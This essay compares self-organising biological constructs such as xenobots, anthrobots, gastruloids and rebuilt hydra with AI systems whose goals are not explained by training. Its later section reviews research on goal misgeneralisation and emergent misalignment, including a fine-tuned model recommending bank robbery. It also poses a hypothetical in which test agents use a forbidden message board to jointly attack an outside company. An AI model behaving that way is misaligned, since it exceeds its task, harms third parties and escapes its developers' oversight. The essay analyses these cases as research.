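Virus researchers were growing airway organoids with their cilia on the outside before the first anthrobot paper came out. They did this because respiratory viruses reach the airway lining from its ciliated side, which faces a closed cavity in an ordinary organoid. *Apical-out airway organoids as a platform for studying viral infections* (2022) describes growing cilia-out organoids without gel from the start. *Apical-Out Human Airway Organoids Modeling SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2023) instead started with ordinary organoids, which turned inside out when the researchers removed the gel and kept them suspended in liquid. Cell counts suggested that the proportions of ciliated and mucus-secreting cells were similar whichever way the organoids faced, and close to those in a real airway.

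Two different methods therefore produce the same arrangement, with the ciliated side facing the open liquid. The cilia of airway lining always face open space, but here, unusually, that space is outside the ball.

*AggreBots*, a 2025 study from Xi Ren's group at Carnegie Mellon University and collaborators, gives the most useful measurements of how such balls behave. The team put 500 airway stem cells in a round-bottomed well, where they formed a ball within a day. Mature balls spin in place when embedded in gel. On a flat floor, most of the team's balls travelled in a looping spiral. Their cilia beat about 7.7 times a second, in line with earlier measurements of cilia from human airways.

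The team then tried to make other shapes by joining balls together. They used day-old balls that had not yet grown cilia, because the beating cilia of mature balls pushed them apart. Groups of three became triangles and groups of four became diamonds, and they still had those shapes at day 20. Pairs shrank to 56 per cent of their starting length. Two equal balls that fused into one without losing volume would shrink to 63 per cent, so the pairs had probably lost some volume, and their length alone doesn't show how rod-like they remained.

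The triangles and diamonds are awkward for the idea that airway cells have a set point for the shape of the whole body. If they had one, bodies that started as balls, triangles and diamonds should have grown more alike. They did become more compact, but 20 days later each still reflected the way the researchers had arranged it. (A defender could reply that the cells needed longer, though most of the reshaping in the pairs happened in the first three days.)

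Triangles and diamonds, but not pairs, travelled faster than round bots with the same number of cells, probably because their larger surface held more cilia. The team also built bots in which some modules were made with cells from people with a mutation that disables cilia, and reports that changing the layout of working cilia changed how the bots moved. This experiment supports the mechanical explanation, whereas the anthrobot researchers had found only a correlation between cilia and path.

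### Gastruloids and the missing head

In mammals, the early embryo forms a body axis while surrounded by tissues that send it signals and will support it in the womb. Gastruloids form an axis without those tissues. *Symmetry breaking, germ layer specification and axial organisation*, published by van den Brink and colleagues in 2014, described the first mouse gastruloids. According to a later review, *Research Advances in Gametogenesis and Embryogenesis Using Pluripotent Stem Cells*, these were aggregates of about 300 embryonic stem cells each, and a median of 30 per cent of the aggregates developed two distinct ends.

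Researchers usually activate Wnt, a signal involved in forming the axis, by adding a chemical to the whole dish, so the chemical can't determine which end of a gastruloid becomes the tail. Turner, Girgin and colleagues (2017), in *Anteroposterior polarity and elongation in the absence of extra-embryonic tissues*, reported that gastruloids formed two distinct ends and grew longer without any localised signal. Anlaş, Gritti and colleagues (2024), in *Early autonomous patterning of the anteroposterior axis in gastruloids*, examined the period before the chemical was added and described the cells' patterning as autonomous from early on.

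Gastruloids only partly resemble normal embryos. According to *A new era of stem cell and developmental biology*, a 2023 review, some mouse gastruloids switch on *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from front to back, in the normal order along their length. But they lack the front of the embryo, including the brain. Biologists assume that the normal process is missing some signals, and have tried blocking Wnt to make gastruloids more like real embryos. They don't appeal to a separate realm of patterns to explain this form, even though no mouse ancestor lived as a trunk without a head.

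A 30 per cent success rate in forming an axis would be disastrous for mouse embryos. The low rate in gastruloids fits the idea that selection made axis formation reliable in an embryo with its usual surroundings, though it may also reflect the culture methods of 2014. Forming an axis also doesn't show that a gastruloid would restore one after damage. An experimenter could test this by cutting a lengthened gastruloid across the middle. If each half developed a complete but shorter axis, the cells would be correcting for the loss. If each half kept only its original part of the axis, the cells would be forming the axis once without regulating it.

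*Notch coordinates self-organization of germ layers and axial polarity* (2026), a study of gastruloids made from sea anemone cells, notes that frog embryos, unlike mouse gastruloids, lose their symmetry before or during fertilisation. A xenobot made from an animal cap cut out in one piece may therefore keep some of the embryo's axial polarity, which could help explain the midline that Levin reports. Separating and mixing the cells would scramble any such polarity, so a fairly easy test would be to compare the flow around xenobots made from mixed cells with the flow around those made from intact caps.

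### Animals rebuilt from loose cells

*Whole-Body Regeneration in Sponges* (2021) describes how separated sponge cells in suspension can do much more than form an axis: they can clump together and develop into a new, working sponge. Small fragments of one species usually regenerate during the growing season, but late in the reproductive cycle most fail to regenerate and die within 20 days. By then, many of the cells that could have become other tissues are turning into eggs and sperm or supporting them.

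Better measurements come from Hydra, a small freshwater polyp with a tube-shaped body, tentacles around its head and a sticky foot. Bailles, Serafini and colleagues (2025), in *Anisotropic stretch biases the self-organization of actin fibers in multicellular Hydra aggregates*, studied clumps of cells from the middle of the body, which contain none of the head or foot tissue that normally directs the body's layout. A clump of 10,000 to 100,000 such cells can form a complete animal within days, without the cells needing to multiply. In roughly the first ten hours, the cells sort themselves into an inner and an outer layer. The clump, now a hollow ball, then repeatedly swells, bursts and deflates. Tentacles appear after a few days, followed by one or more working heads. The resulting animal can feed and reproduce, even though its cells came from many individuals.

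Bailles and colleagues measured how the contractile fibres in the outer layer line up, which they do along the body in an adult. Their score was

order = average of cos 2θ

Here θ is the angle between neighbouring fibres. The score is 1 if all the fibres are parallel and 0 if they point in every direction equally. The average score across 46 clumps rose from 0.47 at 16 hours to 0.77 at 115 hours. The starting value is probably too high, because the clumps had hardly any fibres at 16 hours and the software must have picked up other features of the images.

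When the team made a hole in a clump with a laser, the clump deflated, healed quickly and went back to swelling and bursting. The fibres later showed no fault at the site of the hole. When the team pushed a nylon thread through a clump, the fibres near it ended up parallel to the thread about 50 per cent more often than at right angles to it. Stretching the tissue affected the fibres' direction more strongly. The clumps therefore recovered from a brief injury, but a lasting force could change the pattern of the fibres.

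Larger clumps of hydra cells grew more heads. *Mutual inhibition model of pattern formation* (2026) reproduces this in a simulation where two signals, Wnt and Dickkopf, inhibit each other. Wnt promotes head formation in hydra. The simulated tissue starts as a ball with its signals distributed at random. A small ball develops one axis, while a larger one forms several heads, although the model does not specify their number. The unusual body of a many-headed hydra thus results from a typical process acting in an unusually large piece of tissue.

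Not every clump of cells from such animals forms a new polyp. *Pluripotent, germ cell competent adult stem cells underlie cnidarian regenerative ability* (2023) reports that, in relatives of hydra, researchers needed cells from at least 25 polyps to regrow one, probably because many cells were lost in the process. *Studying evolution of the primary body axis in vivo and in vitro* (2021) reports that, in sea anemones, cells from the mouth half of an early embryo could rebuild a polyp unaided, but cells from the other half could do so only if researchers had injected them beforehand.

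A rebuilt hydra does well on Bourrat and Barron's test because it can maintain itself and multiply. It is also an easy case for selected-effect theory, even though a researcher assembled it in a dish. Its tentacles are for catching food because earlier hydras with such tentacles caught food and left offspring. A body with an unusual origin can still have goals if bodies of that form have a selection history. The claim that xenobots lack such a history must therefore be about their form and way of life, not about how they were assembled.

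### Which features the cells restore

In all four cases, typical and untypical features occur in the same body:

| Starting material | Typical features | Untypical features | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog animal cap | Skin with its usual cell types | A free-swimming ball | New skin grows after the loss of the outer layer |
| Human airway cells | Lining with its ciliated side towards open space | Cilia outside; triangles and diamonds | Lining turns round when the gel is gone |
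| Mouse stem cells | Parts of a head-to-tail axis | No brain or other front regions | Unclear |
| Hydra cells | A polyp that feeds and reproduces | Sometimes several heads | Laser holes heal and development continues |

The best evidence of recovery is for typical features. The triangles made from airway cells and the notches carved in xenobots lasted, but that doesn't show they would come back after damage. Xenobots and anthrobots do recover their rounded shape, which is untypical, but cells that stick together would form it anyway.

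A better test would be to cut a corner off a triangular bot, much like damaging a carved notch in a xenobot. If the bot regrew whichever corner was removed, it would be restoring a shape that is hard to explain by its ancestry or by the physics of sticky cells.

Even then, the explanation might be a local rule that selection preserved for its other effects. If the experimenter cut one head off a two-headed hydra, a new head would probably grow, because hydras regenerate well, and the animal would return to a form that is not typical of its species. But signals that make a head grow wherever there is none nearby could produce that result, and we would expect selection to maintain those signals in one-headed hydras. Levin would need a case in which cells restored an untypical form and no such rule could account for it.

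### Explants, organoids or proto-organisms

Xenobot researchers have classified their creations in different ways. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai and colleagues say that they simply kept animal caps until the caps moved by themselves, but they call the result "functionally closer to a proto-organism than a typical organoid". Ten months later, Fotowat and colleagues, from the same group, described the same basic body as a skin organoid that moves, and called it a biobot for short.

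Researchers who make airway bots also classify them differently. Ren's group calls its bots organoids because they have the same kinds of cells as the airway. In 2025, Gumuskaya and colleagues classed anthrobots as fully cellular biobots, in a scheme that also includes soft robots with no cells. Nanowerk's *Human cells form mobile self-healing structures outside the body* (2025) goes further, stating that anthrobots "do not mimic natural tissues or organs". That is true of their overall form but not of their lining. Gumuskaya and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method builds on the known ability of airway cells to form balls lined with cilia.

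Movement is a weak reason for calling a xenobot a proto-organism. Caps stuck to coated glass grow the same ciliated cells but stay where they are, so if movement were the criterion, changing the dish's coating would turn a proto-organism into a piece of tissue. The case for calling a rebuilt hydra an organism is much stronger, because it feeds and reproduces.

Pai and colleagues could reply that movement changes what happens to the tissue afterwards, since a ball that swims meets particles, walls and other balls. That is a good reason to let explants move and to film them, but the simplest xenobots and anthrobots are still familiar explants, kept in conditions that let them travel. Neurobots and the muscle-driven walkers have a better claim to novelty, because researchers combined tissues in an arrangement that an explant left alone would not produce.

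## AI goals outside the training objective

Neurobots combine skin and nerve cells in an arrangement that no frog has. Developers likewise combine AI models in arrangements that were not part of the models' training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to increase or reduce a quantity called the training objective. The objective shapes a model roughly as selection shapes animals, so an AI goal that the objective doesn't explain is puzzling in much the same way as a xenobot's goal.

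People tend to run together three situations:

- Training gives a model a goal other than the one its developers wanted the objective to teach.
- Developers connect trained models into a group that nobody trained as a group, and the group seems to pursue something.
- A program with no training at all does something that looks purposeful and that nobody wrote into it.

The closest match to a xenobot is a group of AI models that were trained individually but never as a group. A xenobot is a ball of frog cells, and the cells have a selection history although the ball does not. A single trained model is more like an ordinary animal, because training acts on the whole model and can have side effects, just as breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. An untrained program is a poorer match for a xenobot, since even its parts have no history of selection.

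### Learning the wrong goal

The standard example of a wrongly learned goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, jumping over obstacles on the way.

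This is called goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same rewards, so no one could tell from the rewards which goal it had learned. Natural selection leaves the same ambiguity. A frog snaps at small dark pellets as well as flies, because most small, dark, moving things in a pond are worth eating.

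Emergent misalignment is a more surprising result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

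Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The OpenAI team also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Because a score carries very little information, the team suspects that the training draws on something already in the model.

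They looked for it by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, which are recurring patterns in that activity, one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This looks like an old ability reused in a new setting. The model had probably learned to imitate unpleasant characters from human writing, and the fine-tuning brought one of them out.

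### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, repeating both with a different random start. Only two models were more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training early.

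Small models can also become misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers between 27 and 35 per cent of the time.

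Other results are close to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found virtually no change in one of them, Qwen3.8-27B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier study of open models that found rates well under 1 per cent. The rest of the training data also matters. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), when half of the data was ordinary chat, only one of six models showed a significant effect.

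These percentages come from different questions and graders, so they can't be used to rank the models. They still show that knowing only that the data contained insecure code or bad advice is not enough to predict whether a model will become broadly misaligned. Knowing the model's state before fine-tuning seems to help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and could predict from it how aligned the answers would be afterward.

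It is less clear that emergent misalignment gives a model a goal. Most tests consist of one question and one answer. Recommending a bank robbery does not show that a model would work towards one and find a way round obstacles. The video-game program is better evidence of a goal, because it kept heading for the end of the level as its surroundings changed.

Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless training examples. The model may still have had a real goal before that, since Levin and Resnik expect a system with a goal to be open to having the goal changed. A thermostat, for example, regulates the temperature even though its setting is easy to change.

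### Groups that nobody trained as groups

A group of models can develop a preference that its members lack. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired up language models within groups and gave each pair points for choosing the same name from a list. Each model had a record of its own recent rounds and no information about the rest of its group. Each group still settled on a shared name. Some groups favoured particular names even though the models had shown no preference when tested individually.

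Nobody had trained these groups, so the result resembles the behaviour of a xenobot made from cells with familiar abilities. The explanation may be similarly plain. If each model were slightly more likely to switch to one name than to another after failing to match its partner, the difference wouldn't show in its first choice but would build up over many rounds.

A name shared by a group of models is also fairly stable, because changing it requires a large enough minority that always uses a different name. No one has shown that much persistence in a xenobot's piles. But a country's rule about which side of the road to drive on is stable for the same reason. Each driver wants to avoid a crash, so the rule can last without the country having a goal of its own.

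Suppose a developer has many agents (models that can take actions such as running programs) work separately on a cybersecurity test. The agents find a shared message board they were not meant to use, and many of them join an attack on an outside company, although nobody has asked them to coordinate. In this hypothetical case, the agents would look more like a group with a goal.

Training could explain much of this. Developers commonly train agents by scoring their work, so the agents might attack the company because they had learned to do whatever seemed likely to raise their score. The models would also have learned from human writing, which is full of examples of people sharing tips and dividing up jobs. Whether the developer had trained these agents in teams would matter a great deal, because a group with some training of its own would be less like a xenobot.

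Numbers alone can also make a group behave differently from its members. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of starting some forbidden action, the probability that at least one of them starts it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an unwanted behaviour, the chance that at least one starts it is about 63 per cent. If the other agents tend to copy what they read on a shared board, the whole group may then join in. A developer who tested a single agent 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The group's behaviour would be new to the developer, but it would come entirely from a rare tendency in each agent and a common tendency to copy.

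An experimenter could look for a group goal by running AI agents in a sealed simulation, with and without a way to communicate. If a communicating group did a job that isolated agents never attempted, the experimenter could remove the agents doing that job and wipe the messages about it. If other agents repeatedly took the job up again, the group would be correcting for a disturbance. The experimenter would still have to check whether each agent, placed in the same position, would have chosen the job anyway.

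### Numbers that sort themselves

The sorting algorithms in which Levin's group looks for free lunches are short programs that put a list of numbers in order. Such a program normally controls the whole list. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, instead had each number, which they called a cell, follow a rule of its own:

- A bubble cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
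- An insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left-hand neighbour if that neighbour is larger.
- A selection cell aims for the far left of the list. It takes that place if the number there is larger, and otherwise tries the next place along.

All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers. The team then mixed two rules at random in one list. No cell had any information about which rule its neighbours followed, but during the sort, cells with the same rule tended to end up side by side. The team measured the share of cells whose neighbour followed the same rule. It began and ended at about 0.5, as expected by chance, and rose in between:

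| Rules in the list | Highest share with two different rules | Highest share with one rule under two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The last column is a control in which the labels meant nothing. Its values are above 0.5 because the share fluctuates during a sort and the team recorded the highest point. The clustering that needs explaining is therefore the difference between the columns, which is 0.04 to 0.12.

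Differences in speed probably explain most of the clustering. A list of selection cells takes about 1,100 swaps to sort, while a list of bubble or insertion cells takes about 2,450 to 2,480. In a mixed list, small numbers that follow the selection rule reach the left-hand end early and sit next to one another until the slower small numbers arrive and separate them. Zhang and colleagues also give this explanation. Bubble and insertion cells, which need nearly the same number of swaps, cluster least when mixed. The clustering they do show may occur because insertion cells have to wait their turn and bubble cells don't.

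The team also used lists with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, where cells with the same rule can stay together without putting the numbers out of order. In mixtures that included selection cells, the clusters lasted to the end of the sort. Zhang and colleagues write that the clustering seems to "aim for a specific parameter value". But none of the rules ever swaps two equal numbers, so if an experimenter broke up the clusters by shuffling the 5s in a finished list, the 5s would stay shuffled. Clustering is therefore not a goal by Levin and Resnik's own standard of persistence, because the cells don't restore the clusters.

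### Going backwards to get ahead

The study's other main finding is "delayed gratification", meaning that a list becomes less ordered for a while and more ordered later. The team froze some cells in place as obstacles. Lists of bubble cells scored 0.24 on the team's measure of delayed gratification with no frozen cells and 0.37 with three. The score rose from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion cells and showed no clear trend for selection cells. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lists backtrack more when something is in the way, as an animal might walk away from food to get round a fence.

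A list of four bubble cells shows why the backtracking may be less than it seems. The paper counts a cell as in order if it is larger than the cell to its left, and the first cell always counts. Another way to measure order is to count all the pairs, neighbours or not, that are the wrong way round:

| List | Cells in order | Pairs the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
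| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap is a step backwards that leads to a later gain by the paper's measure, but every swap is progress by the number of wrong pairs. This holds for any list of bubble or insertion cells, because they only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrong pair. Frozen cells prevent some swaps but can't make any swap add a wrong pair. The two rules whose scores rose with more frozen cells are therefore the two that never move a list further from sorted order by this count. They also had most of that score when no cells were frozen and there was no obstacle to go round.

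The distributed lists handled frozen cells better than ordinary sorting programs did, which could be useful to an engineer. But Zhang and colleagues describe the cells' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", and Kriegman describes the movement of xenobots in similar terms.

Levin draws a much larger lesson in a talk, *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, where he calls the clustering a "side quest" that is basically nowhere in the algorithm. A forum user, vladiim, objects in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once each number makes its own moves, Levin is studying many small agents that follow local rules, not the original algorithm. Researchers, vladiim adds, have known for decades that such agents form patterns. The objection is fair when applied to the talk, which presents the result as a discovery about six familiar lines of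 code. It is weaker against the paper, which explains the change openly.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston takes a middle position in *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. On his theory, one may describe each number as if it were trying to make its surroundings predictable, and a neighbour with the same rule is more predictable. But he adds that simulating similar systems doesn't require this description. Such a goal-based description may still suggest experiments, but it isn't evidence that the numbers have goals.

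Zhang and colleagues accept that everything in the lists follows from the rules, but say that the clustering was extremely hard to predict. That is a reasonable warning about the limits of foresight for anyone who builds systems from many interacting parts. But the same explanation accounts for both the sorting and the clustering.

### Where the comparison with xenobots fails

Even a group of trained agents differs from a xenobot in ways that affect whether it has goals. Living cells maintain themselves and rebuild the larger structure they belong to. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) lists growth by self-assembly and continuous reconstruction among the principles it contrasts with current AI. One of its examples is the newt kidney, where eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a small tube. If researchers make the cells enormous, a single cell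 bends round on itself to form the same tube.

AI models do not maintain themselves as organisms do. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, and a company pays for the electricity and replaces broken machines. On the organisational account, a group of AI agents therefore has no goals of its own, however purposeful it looks. This could change to some extent if the agents restarted one another after crashes and obtained their own computing power, because the group would then help to maintain its parts.

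On the feedback account, the case for goals is stronger for an individual AI agent than for a xenobot. An agent whose program fails a test can read the error message, change the program and try again, so the result of its action affects what it does next. Nobody has found similar feedback in how xenobots swim. Someone who doubts that xenobots have goals because they don't steer has no similar reason to doubt that individual AI agents have them, although the doubt may still apply to the group of agents.

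The parts also have different histories. Nothing in the ancestry of frog skin resembles a free-swimming ball, but a language model's training text contains many descriptions of teams, conspiracies and rebellious machines. Agents that form a team without instructions may be imitating those descriptions, which makes their behaviour harder to call new, even if nobody trained them as a group.

AI systems, however, are much easier to study than xenobots. An experimenter can copy a group of agents exactly, run the copy with one change, and read every message. The developer may also have a record of the training, whereas nobody has a record of the millions of years of selection that shaped frog skin.

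### Predicting goals from training records

The value of such a record depends on which view of the constructs is right. If their cells' history explains their goals, the record of each model's training is the best place to start. Emergent misalignment supports this, but it also shows how much of the record a developer would need. The fine-tuning data contained insecure code and no hostile characters, so the explanation probably lies in the far larger body of text used earlier in training. Even controlling that text may not prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports misalignment after narrow fine-tuning with all four versions of the early training data tested.

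If a system's goals depend on its makers' choices, then the evidence about those goals includes records that developers might not think of as training. Suppose a company tries 20 ways of connecting its agents and keeps the one that completes the most tasks. If the agents in that version share notes, they do so partly because sharing notes raised the score. The company selected the group without training it, much as the xenobot team selected one walker from 100 designs. To predict what the group will pursue, an investigator would need to know about the 19 rejected versions too.

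A sceptic would want a disturbance test before searching the records for a goal's source, because the goal may not exist. In the sorting lists, for example, the rules never maintain the "preference" for similar neighbours, so searching for its origin would have been pointless.

On the organisational account, a system's training can help explain how it came to work as it does, but doesn't determine its goals. Two groups of agents with identical training could have different goals if one had to earn its own computing time and the other didn't. To identify those goals, an investigator would have to look at what currently keeps each group running.

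Levin's view covers machines as well as living bodies. In the talk, he suggests that developers force language models to produce language, and that the models' own motivations may have little to do with what they say. If he is right, both a model's answers and its training data, even if fully recorded, could mislead an investigator about the model's goals.

His main support is the sorting experiment, which doesn't show any motivation. The claim about language models is also hard to test because he doesn't say what such a motivation would make a model do. He could name a quantity that training gives no reason to expect a model to maintain, such as some pattern in its internal activity, and predict its value in advance. Researchers could then push the quantity away from that value while the model was running and see whether it returned.
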